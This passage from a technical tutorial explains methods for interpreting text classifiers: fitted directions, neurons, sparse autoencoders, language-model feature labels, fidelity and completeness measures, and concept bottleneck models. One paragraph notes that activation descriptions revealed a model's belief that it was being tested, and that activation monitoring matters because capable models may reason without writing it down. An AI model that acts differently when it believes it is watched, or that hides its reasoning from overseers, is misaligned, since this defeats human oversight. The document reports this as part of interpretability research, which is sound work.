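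| Moving along the direction has more effect than a random step of the same length | The later layers respond to this direction | The direction has the wrong name |
| Editing the property changes the output | The classifier as a whole responds to the property | The edit changed something else as well |
| Changing only the part along the direction reproduces the edit's effect | The response to the edit passes along this direction | The edit changed a second property that lies along the same direction |

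If a test shows no effect, one can conclude only that the classifier did not need the property, in the form tested, for those documents. When erasing "scary" at one layer has no effect, the network may still use fright in an earlier layer, or a later layer may use it in a form that a linear eraser does not remove. When editing a review has no effect, the other words in the review may have been enough for the classifier to recognise the genre.

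## Finding features without a list of words

Fitting directions to words can only find properties that some word in the list indicates. A classifier may rely on other properties, such as a text's length, its sarcastic tone or its last character. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT in which the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop. A classifier could use this difference to tell the two kinds apart, but a list of words would not reveal it.

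Researchers can find such properties by taking features from the network itself and naming them afterwards. They then need to check the names carefully, because even the documents that score highest on a random direction can seem to belong together.

### Single neurons

The simplest candidates are the network's own units, or neurons, since each already gives one number per document. The best-known example is the "sentiment neuron" found by Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever (2017). They trained an LSTM, a network that reads text in order and updates a list of numbers as it goes, to predict how Amazon reviews continue. One of its neurons strongly predicted whether a review was positive, although the training used no sentiment labels.

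Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much the sentiment neuron matters. They trained linear classifiers on all the network's neurons, on all except that one, and on that one alone. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on four collections of reviews.

| Neurons used | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
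| All | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

The sentiment neuron alone does almost as well as the whole layer, but removing it lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the other neurons must hold much the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 neurons, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. The comparison is a little unfair, because these classifiers could combine 100 numbers instead of using one. Still, someone who studied only the sentiment neuron would miss much of what the layer encodes about sentiment.

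The classifiers in the table used the neurons' values after the network had read the last word, which made them easy to mislead. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every test review in the Stanford collection, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the neurons fell from 91.8% to 52.2%. With values averaged over the whole review, accuracy stayed at about 89%.

Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, named neurons in a text classifier. They trained an LSTM with 64 neurons in its last hidden layer to sort news articles from the AG News dataset into world, sports, business, and science and technology. For each of these neurons, they collected the articles that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and picked out the most characteristic words. They dropped words that were also common in articles that activated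 the neuron only a little, and used the dictionary WordNet to turn the rest into noun concepts.

This gave labels for 53 neurons. The language model GPT-4 then wrote 20 sentences with each neuron's concept and 20 without it. A label passed if at least 80% of the sentences with the concept activated the neuron. Thirty-one labels passed on the first half of the sentences, and 25 of these passed again on the second half.

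The labels mostly follow the four categories. Seven of the 25 are about Iraq and Gaza, seven about sport, six about software and three about companies. A neuron that responds to any world news would pass the test for "Baghdad", because sentences about Baghdad are usually world news. Sentences about an election in Brazil would be a better test, because they are world news but not about Baghdad. The method still depends on words, so it could not have found the full stops.

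The percentages also seem to contain an error. For 15 of the 25 neurons, the rank test results imply that every sentence with the concept activated the neuron more than every sentence without it. But the percentages for the same neurons put some sentences with the concept below the threshold and some without it above. The program may have set the threshold separately for each group of ten sentences, at 80% of the group's maximum. The sentence that activated the neuron most in each group would then always pass, which would explain why no neuron has a figure below 10% for the sentences without the concept. If so, the rank test is better evidence for the labels than the percentages.

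### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

Many neurons are harder to name because they respond to several things. The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues described in the paper that popularized the linear representation hypothesis. A network can represent more useful features than a layer has neurons by giving the features directions that are not quite at right angles.

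Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features: "gore" at (1, 0), "songs" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "trials" at (−0.5, −0.87). Each neuron responds to more than one feature. A film with only gore lies at (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the next layer turns negative numbers into zero, these become 1, 0 and 0, which correctly represents gore as present and the other two as absent. A film with both gore and songs lies at (0.5, 0.87), and its dot product with each of those two directions is about 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

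*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out other possible causes of a neuron responding to more than one feature. For example, in a layer with two neurons, "scary" could lie along (1, 1) and "funny" along (1, −1). Each neuron would then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Some researchers now think the problem was exaggerated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a 2023 study of a small language model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related ones. Cammarata thinks neurons gradually come to respond to related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to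 detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The estimates are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for weak activations.

Other recent work also supports looking at neurons first. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as the ones a sparse autoencoder finds, the method described next. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

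These results come from large language models and may not apply to a classifier with 100 hidden units. They also concern the neurons inside a transformer's layers, not the coordinates of the activation vector that passes from layer to layer. Each of these neurons adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to that activation vector.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its own directions instead of using the neurons. Suppose a layer gives vectors $h$ of $d$ numbers and we want $m$ features, where $m$ is usually larger than $d$. The autoencoder has two parts:

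1. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}})$. With ReLU, each feature is either absent (zero) or present to some degree.
2. The decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions, $\hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature.

Training adjusts both parts to minimise a loss, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives in its common form:

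$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}|z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the feature values, so only a few features are active for each document. $\lambda$ controls the balance between the two terms.

A two-dimensional layer with three directions of length 1, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), shows why the penalty matters. If a film lies at (1.2, 1.6), the autoencoder could rebuild it exactly from the first two directions, with values 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with value 2. With $\lambda=0.1$ the penalty is 0.28 for the first solution and 0.20 for the second, so training favours the single feature. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the values smaller.

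As a side effect, the penalty makes feature values too small. In the example, the loss is lowest when the third feature has a value of 1.95 instead of 2. A variant called TopK avoids this by removing the penalty and instead keeping only the $k$ largest values for each document and setting the rest to zero.

Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, which correspond roughly to the filter and the pattern of a fitted direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, cite Haufe and colleagues for this distinction and treat the decoder vector as the feature's direction, because the encoder vector may also contain weights that help cancel other signals.

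The researcher chooses the number of features. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a post by Anthropic, compares this number to a knob that sets the resolution. A small autoencoder might have one feature for horror, while a larger one might have separate features for zombies, ghosts and serial killers.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a related problem called absorption, in which a specific feature can take over part of a broader one. If the "zombie" direction includes what zombie films share with other horror films, the autoencoder can represent a zombie film with one active feature instead of two, which lowers the penalty. The "horror" feature is then inactive for zombie films even though the layer encodes that they are horror films, so an inactive feature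 does not show that the property is absent.

### An autoencoder built for text classifiers

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on vectors from an enormous number of tokens. A classification task may supply only tens of thousands of texts, with one useful vector for each. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, designed ClassifSAE for this situation. It is a TopK autoencoder with at most 10 active features per text and two additions:

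- **A small classifier**, trained together with the autoencoder, has to predict the network's own answers from a subset of the features. This concentrates the information relevant to the task in that subset, and the researchers discard the other features afterwards.
- **A limit on how often a feature is active.** In each batch of 500 texts, a feature can be active for 50 without any penalty. If it is active for more, the loss increases by its values on all but the 50 texts with the highest values.

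The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TopK}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TopK}}$ is mainly the reconstruction error, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the small classifier's error and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$ is the penalty on features that are active too often.

Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with a plain TopK autoencoder and three other methods. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for statistically independent directions. ConceptSHAP learns concepts that can be used to recover the classifier's answers. HI-Concept also rewards concepts whose removal changes those answers. They used each method to find 20 concepts in each of seven language models, which classified news topics, film reviews, and the sentiment and offensiveness of tweets. The table averages the results over the seven models.

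| Method | Answers unchanged after rebuilding the vector | Answers changed by removing a feature | Similarity of a feature's texts | Texts that activate a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98% | 3% | 0.02 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 95% | 3% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99% | 21% | 0.12 | 51% |
| Plain TopK autoencoder | 95% | 7% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 97% | 13% | 0.41 | 9% |

The third column counts only texts that activate the feature. The fourth column shows how similar in meaning these texts are, as measured by a separate language model. A value of 0.41 means that two texts that activate the same feature are on average 0.41 standard deviations more similar than two random texts from the collection.

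On average, ClassifSAE has the most coherent features and HI-Concept's features have the largest effect on the answers, but the results vary widely between models. In BERT, removing a feature changed 9.9% of answers with ClassifSAE and 2.0% with the plain autoencoder. In the two largest models, ClassifSAE's additions to the plain autoencoder made little difference: removing a feature changed 11.3% of answers with ClassifSAE and 11.6% with the plain autoencoder in one, and 17.6% and 16.0% in the other. ClassifSAE was also much faster than HI-Concept, taking 14 minutes instead of 84 for the largest model.

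Part of the gain in similarity probably comes from the limit on how often a feature can be active. AG News has four equally common topics, so a feature that is active for 60% of the articles must cover at least three of them, while one that is active for 10% can stay within a single topic. Even a random sample of sports articles would be more similar to one another than articles drawn from all four topics. To show that a feature means something more specific than a topic, one would have to compare its texts with a random sample of the same size from the same topic.

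The small classifier's error has 100 times the weight of the reconstruction error, which could push features towards restating the category. But the features for AG News include one for technology companies and another for cybersecurity and spam, which are both narrower than the category "science and technology". The within-class tests described earlier would show how many of the 20 features add information beyond the label.

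The test of removing a feature also has a weakness, since the researchers ran the rest of the network on the rebuilt vector, which lacks whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes to the original vector:

$$h'=h+W_{\text{dec}}(z'-z)$$

where $z'$ contains the edited feature values. Any change in the output then comes from the edit and not from the reconstruction error.

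### Learned features and fitted directions

Le Bail and colleagues did not compare their features with directions fitted from labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues made that comparison for ordinary sparse autoencoders, using 113 yes-or-no tasks and the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the yes and no examples and trained a logistic regression on them. They also trained five standard kinds of classifier directly on the activation vectors.

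Kantamneni and colleagues then simulated a researcher who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding autoencoder features to the available methods changed the choice for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. On average, the features also didn't help when examples were scarce, when one answer was rare or when some labels were wrong, although the researchers had expected them to. When the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, autoencoder features often did worse than logistic regression on the activations.

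In one result, a weak comparison exaggerated the advantage of autoencoder features. They beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last token's vector. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder features could draw on all the tokens, but fell to 8.7% when the standard methods could too.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, found a similar gap in detecting concepts. They used a language model to write 144 training texts for each concept, half with the concept and half without it. The difference of means was among the best methods, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. However, the concepts came from automatic labels for the autoencoder's features, so a feature with a wrong label scored poorly even if it detected some other property perfectly.

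Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better labels would help with the other half of AxBench, which uses features to steer what a model writes. They matched features to the tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange. Features chosen this way steered far better than Wu and colleagues had reported. They came close to a standard fine-tuning method but still did worse than asking the model in the prompt. Labels may not explain the whole improvement, because Jørgensen and Hansen also selected features with a strong effect on the output and chose the step size separately for each one.

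Fitted directions can still have a large advantage. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of making a model answer in a chosen language, where the difference of means scored 84.5 on the original activations and 42.3 on autoencoder features. The two scores came from different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the only cause of the gap.

Fitting a direction is therefore usually better when we can name a property and collect examples of it, but learned features are more useful when we do not know what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues found the full-stop clue because the feature that best separated ChatGPT's texts from people's was active mainly on punctuation. They later found the same clue by running an ordinary classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it responded most. But a single classifier gives one direction that mixes all its clues, while an autoencoder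 can list several separately.

Such a list can also help explain a classifier's mistakes. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that shows which categories the classifier confuses among the texts that activate each feature. One of its features for news articles responds to sports statistics. If the classifier often put articles with this feature in the wrong category, a researcher could collect more articles with and without such statistics, fit a direction to them and test whether the classifier uses it.

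Random neurons predicted sentiment so well that a control with random features is worthwhile here too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes such a control in its tests on AG News and other collections, training classifiers on 20 randomly chosen active features.

### Labels written by language models

An autoencoder can have thousands of features, too many for people to name by hand. The usual solution is to give a language model some texts that strongly activate a feature and ask it to describe what they have in common. A language model given only this description then predicts which new texts activate the feature, and the description's score is how well those predictions match the real activations.

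A feature's automatic description can be wrong. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, one feature identified Italian places almost perfectly but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". A description can also be too broad. Another feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC was only 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase, which a test with only English sentences would not have revealed.

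The choice of test texts can also hide a label that is too narrow. Suppose a feature is active for all gory films but most active for those with zombies. A language model that sees only the films with the highest activations may call it "zombies", and the label will get a high score if the test also uses only such films. Testing the label on films with weaker activations would reveal the mistake.

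Scores can also overstate how good a description is when the feature is rare. Suppose a feature is active for 1 in 1,000 documents, and its description fits all of these but also 1% of the others. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive documents, predictions based on the description are 99.5% accurate. But in a collection of 100,000 documents, the description fits 100 active documents and 999 inactive ones, so only 9% of the documents it fits activate the feature.

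Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend testing descriptions on difficult counter-examples, texts that seem to have the described property but lack it. They also cite experiments with language models whose weights were random. In several settings, autoencoder features from these models got overall interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. A high score may thus reflect structure that was present before training, as with the untrained copies of classifiers discussed earlier.

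If labelled documents are available, one can name features without a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen give each feature the tag it predicts best, using a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is:

$$F_1^{c}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+w\,FP+FN},\qquad w=\frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count the true positives, false positives and false negatives. $\pi$ is the share of documents with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a reference share that is the same for every tag. Using the same reference share removes the bias towards common words noted earlier. In the earlier example, the useful classifier had a much lower F1 for the rare word than for the common one. With $\pi_0=0.5$, both words score 0.86. Jørgensen and Hansen used 0.001, which penalises false positives much more heavily. This method can only assign names from the list of tags, so it has the same limit as a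 list of words.

A newer approach describes a whole activation vector instead of naming directions one by one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to turn a vector into a written description and another to rebuild the vector from that description. The descriptions became more informative during training, and some mentioned things that the model being studied had not written, such as its belief that it was being tested. But because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, a description could contain false details that barely affect the rebuilt vector. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team wants better ways to monitor activations directly because more capable models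 may do more of their thinking without writing it down. People who read only the models' outputs and written reasoning could then miss problems.

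## Measuring how much of the classifier's behaviour the features explain

A network can respond to every feature on a list even if its answers depend mostly on something else. To find out how much the list leaves out, one can try to predict the network's answers from the features alone.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Ager's depth-3 trees look like such a test, but they predict the true categories, and Ager did not mean them to copy the network. The fidelity of an explanation is how often it predicts the network's own answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. A tree can be as accurate as the network and still have low fidelity. Suppose that each is right about 700 of 1,000 films on a task with two classes:

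| | Both right | Only the network right | Only the tree right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mistakes | 700 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 100% |
| Unrelated mistakes | 490 | 210 | 210 | 90 | 58% |
| No shared mistakes | 400 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 40% |

In general, if the two accuracies on such a task are $a$ and $b$, the agreement can lie anywhere between $|a+b-1|$ and $1-|a-b|$.

To measure fidelity, one trains the tree on the network's predictions instead of the true categories and counts how often the tree and the network agree on new documents. An overfitted network classifies nearly all of its training documents correctly, so a tree trained on its predictions for those documents learns little about the network's mistakes. It is better to use documents the network never trained on, half to fit the tree and half to test it.

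High agreement can still be weak evidence that the features explain the network's behaviour. If the network is right 90% of the time, the true categories alone predict 90% of its answers. Suppose the refitted tree agrees with the network on 97% of the documents the network gets right and 57% of those it gets wrong. The overall fidelity is 93%, only three points better than the true categories, but the tree reproduces more than half of the network's mistakes, and the true categories reproduce none. For rare genres, kappa is again a better measure than percentage agreement.

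Low agreement may be due to the tree rather than the features. A depth-3 tree sorts documents into at most eight groups, while the network's last layer adds up weighted values from every unit. A linear model that uses the same features is a useful comparison, but with enough features it can match the network whatever those features represent. NNET-B's last hidden layer has 100 units, so a film's scores on 100 linearly independent directions determine its whole activation vector. A linear model could then reproduce every genre score exactly, even if the directions were random. High fidelity is evidence for the named features only if there are few of them and the same number of random directions does worse.

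Even then, the tree may not work the way the network does. It might predict the horror label from "zombie" when the network relies on "gore", and only tests like erasure can show which feature the network uses.

### Completeness scores

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a similar test that uses part of the network itself instead of a tree. They reduce each text to its scores on a set of concept vectors. A small extra network learns to turn these scores back into activation vectors, and the rest of the original network classifies the result. The completeness of the set is

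$$\eta=\frac{A_{\text{concepts}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{network}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

where $A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy achieved from the concept scores, $A_{\text{network}}$ is the network's normal accuracy and $A_{\text{random}}$ is the accuracy of guessing. A set that loses no accuracy scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing scores 0.

Yeh and colleagues describe completeness as how well the concepts recover the network's predictions, but their formula uses accuracy on the true labels. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97 for a network that classified about 90% of IMDB film reviews correctly. Since guessing gives 50%, the accuracy with the four concepts must have been about 89%. Two classifiers with these accuracies could agree on anything from 79% to 99% of the reviews.

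Later papers describe completeness in the same way. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) evaluates it by how well one can recover the prediction, and *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) interprets the score as whether the concepts are enough to decode the model's output. Replacing the true labels with the network's predictions would make the formula measure fidelity, with $A_{\text{network}}$ equal to 1.

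The four concepts also give more than four numbers per review. Yeh and colleagues divided each review into ten-word parts and scored each part on all four concepts, so a review with 100 parts gives 400 numbers.

Two of the concepts are negative, with frequent words such as "worst", "awful" and "not", and the other two are mostly positive, with words such as "love" and "excellent". The concepts may therefore add little to the labels "positive" and "negative". Such overlap would not lower the completeness score. In the last hidden layer of a two-class network, a single direction that follows the difference between the two classes' scores could reach a completeness of about 1 without adding any information beyond the label.

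A further experiment gives better evidence that the concepts affect the network's output. The researchers added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review. The network's average score was 0.516 without added phrases. It fell to 0.103 and 0.364 with phrases from the two negative concepts, and rose to 0.594 and 0.678 with phrases from the other two.

An average over many texts can also hide rare behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a sparse autoencoder with 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. The language model whose activations it was trained on could answer questions about intersections of individual streets, but the autoencoder apparently had no features for these. Such missing features would affect so few texts that they would hardly change a completeness score.

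### Predicting answers from an explanation

Trees and completeness scores test the features' numbers but not their names. To test both, researchers can show someone an explanation of a classifier and ask them to predict its answers. Such studies are expensive with people, so Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used language models as the participants. Each test has three phases:

1. The participant reads a description of the task. In some versions it also sees the most important concepts for each class, described by, for example, the five words that activate each concept most.
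2. In most versions, it sees example texts with the classifier's answers, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each answer.
3. It predicts the classifier's answers for new texts. It gets no explanations here, because they could give the answers away.

The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini in 24,560 settings, covering four collections of texts and five classifiers, and cost about $7. Non-negative matrix factorization ranked first. It represents each activation vector as a sum of concepts, without subtracting any. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second, ahead of using single neurons as concepts. Two other standard methods did worse than no explanation.

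The explanations clearly helped only after Poché and colleagues replaced class names like "Surgeon" with labels like "Class_0". They suspect that, with the real names, GPT-4o-mini classified the texts itself and ignored the concepts. They also point out that there is no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and found problems in both versions. They chose test texts so that the classifier misclassified half of them, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. With real class names, participants that saw no examples or explanations scored above 0.7 on several collections, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably some texts mislead most language models in the same way, or have doubtful labels.

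For the version with hidden class names, the researchers added a baseline in which each "concept" is the name of a class. They told the participant, for instance, that "Class_0" goes with "surgeon". This baseline beat every real method, although it contains no information about how the classifier decides. A direction that only restates the class name "horror" would have the same unfair advantage.

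With real class names, explanations helped most on a set of online comments labelled with emotions such as "anger" and "annoyance". The classifier's F1 on this task was only 0.54. The participants could not easily solve the task alone, so they had more to gain from information about the classifier. Poché and colleagues recommend including many of the classifier's mistakes, adding the class-name baseline and using several language models. For film genres, the best test texts would be about films that the classifier puts in a surprising genre.

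### Classifiers that have to decide through named features

We can avoid the question of fidelity by building a classifier that computes its answer from the features. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) describes the usual design, in which the network turns a text into a vector, the vector into concept scores, and the concept scores into a label. For a restaurant review, the concept "Food" might be positive, negative or unknown.

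In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for concepts related to each class and got between 208 and 476 per task. Another language model scored how similar each text was to each concept, and the classifier learned to reproduce these scores. A final linear layer chose the class. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with that of RoBERTa trained in the ordinary way.

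| | Film reviews (SST2) | Yelp reviews | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| Concept classifier | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Concept classifier, corrected scores | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |

Without the correction, deciding through concepts lowers accuracy by between one and five percentage points. The correction seems to remove this loss, but it uses the true label of each training text, setting a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT suggested that concept for a different class. For example, if an article about the sale of a football club is labelled "business", the classifier learns that the concept "football team" is absent from it. The unit with this name then detects sports articles more than mentions of football teams, so the correction raises accuracy partly by making the names less accurate. Accuracy without the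 correction is a better guide to how much is lost by deciding through concepts that mean what their names suggest, though it also reflects the similarity model's errors.

Classifiers can lose less accuracy if they learn their own concepts and researchers name them afterwards. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) took this approach with concepts from several layers of a transformer. Accuracy on AG News was 94.4%, compared with 94.8% for ordinary RoBERTa, and F1 for detecting toxic comments was 0.708, compared with 0.716. The loss was larger on the emotion dataset, especially for rare emotions.

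They also removed the ten concepts that contributed most to each answer. For toxic comments that the classifier had recognised, this lowered the predicted probability by 0.35 on average, while removing ten random concepts lowered it by 0.003. The random control is weak because only about 22 concepts were clearly active, and most random choices would miss them. Removing ten random active concepts would be a fairer comparison.

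In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) try to keep the number of concepts small. They start with an ordinary classifier, the "teacher", and the features of a sparse autoencoder. They fit a linear model to predict the teacher's scores from the features chosen so far, add the feature from a shortlist that best accounts for the remaining error, and repeat. At each step, they record how much of the variation in the teacher's scores the chosen features explain, which directly measures fidelity.

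However, they train the final classifier on the true labels. Across six image and two text collections, its accuracy stayed close to the teacher's, and it used fewer concepts than comparable methods. But two classifiers with similar accuracy can disagree about many documents. Even a perfect concept classifier would explain only its own answers, so it can replace a network like NNET-B but not explain it.

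### Names that hold for only one collection

A feature's name can also depend on the texts used to find it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. They then looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a chosen neuron in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one of the Wikipedia sets began with dates and described events, and those from the novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

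Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random selections. So random directions seem as meaningful in BERT as they did in the image classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues studied. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections. This average is probably based on few neurons, since they judged only 25 sets for neurons.

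They attribute the illusion partly to sentences from different collections occupying different regions of the space. The sentences furthest along a given direction can therefore be about different subjects in different collections. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the top ten from each collection seem to share a theme.

Some directions keep their meaning across collections. The researchers sorted each collection by a neuron's activation, divided it into fifths and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. In a single collection, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections. This is still more than the 0.5% or so expected if the trends in different collections were unrelated, so some trends are general but most are not.

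Term directions don't depend on names guessed from ten sentences, but a "scary" direction fitted to film reviews may still rank newsgroup posts by something other than how scary they are. This doesn't affect explanations of how a network classifies film reviews, but anyone using the direction to predict how the network would classify book reviews should first label some book reviews and check the ranking against those labels. A tree fitted to the network's answers needs the same check. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) warns that simplified versions of a network can lead to wrong conclusions about how it behaves on new data.

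### Features that matter only in combination

Testing features one at a time can miss some that matter. Yeh and colleagues give an example in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present. Suppose that half of all films are frightening and half are funny, independently of each other, and that a network answers "yes" if a film is exactly one of these. Knowing only whether a film is frightening doesn't help us predict the answer, and the same is true of knowing only whether it is funny. Each concept therefore has a completeness of 0 on its own, although the two together have a completeness of 1.

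A linear model that uses both features can be right about at most three-quarters of these films. A two-level tree could be right about all of them, but the usual training method might not find that tree, because it chooses the first feature to split on by how much each one helps on its own, and here neither does.

Yeh and colleagues divide the credit by averaging how much each concept adds to the completeness across every order in which the concepts can be added. In this example, whichever concept comes second adds 1, so each gets 0.5. The shares should add up to the completeness of the whole set. For the four IMDB concepts they add up to 0.90 instead of the reported 0.97, so the two results may come from different runs.

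Each class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so features can combine in this way only in earlier layers. But a dot product may still give an inaccurate value for a feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes between a layer that stores features as directions and one from which a linear readout can recover them. In the earlier example of superposition, a film with both gore and songs scored half as high on each feature as a film with only that feature. An explanation built on such scores could have low fidelity even though its directions are correct.

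### Features with more than one dimension

Some properties have values that cannot be ranked from low to high. Suppose a layer represents the season in which a film is set, with winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). Along the "winter" direction, these seasons score 1, 0, −1 and 0. The score identifies winter films but does not distinguish spring from autumn.

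Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found arrangements like this in language models. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation of the space splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude together could be reducible, because they might vary independently. They looked for irreducible features by grouping similar directions from a sparse autoencoder, rebuilding the activation vectors from one group at a time and examining the shape those vectors formed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles.

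They then asked two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They moved the model's representation of the day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector, so the models use the circles. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

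It is not clear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2 and do not know why they did not find more interpretable features.

Chris Olah of Anthropic replied that the linear representation hypothesis had mixed two claims. The first is that every feature has a single dimension. The second is that features behave linearly, so their vectors add when the features occur together and get longer when a feature is stronger. The circles contradict only the first claim, and Olah considers the second more important. He adds that a single property chosen in advance, such as "Monday", still corresponds to a direction. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in the second, broader sense.

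Term directions therefore remain valid, but a list of them can misrepresent how the network organises a property. Seven weekday directions would look like seven features, although the network may have only one. Averaging them would not solve this. If the days are evenly spaced around a circle, their differences cancel out, and the average can show at most that a text mentions a weekday, not which one.

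### What to report

Someone who claims that a set of features explains a classifier should state:

- the layer, the documents and the counter-examples used to find the directions
- the number of features, and whether a tree, a linear model or something else turns them into a prediction
- whether that model learned from the network's answers or from the true categories
- how often it agrees with the network on new documents, with a separate figure for the network's mistakes
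- how well the true categories and the same number of random directions predict the network's answers
- which features change the network's output when someone changes them
- the collections on which people checked the names

A statement of how much the features explain a horror-film classifier's behaviour might include this passage (the numbers are invented): "On 2,000 films that neither model had seen, a depth-3 tree given 20 features from NNET-B's last hidden layer agreed with the network on 96% of films (kappa 0.78) and reproduced 55% of the network's mistakes. A tree given 20 random directions instead had a kappa of 0.40. We fitted the tree to the network's answers and checked the features' names only on film reviews."
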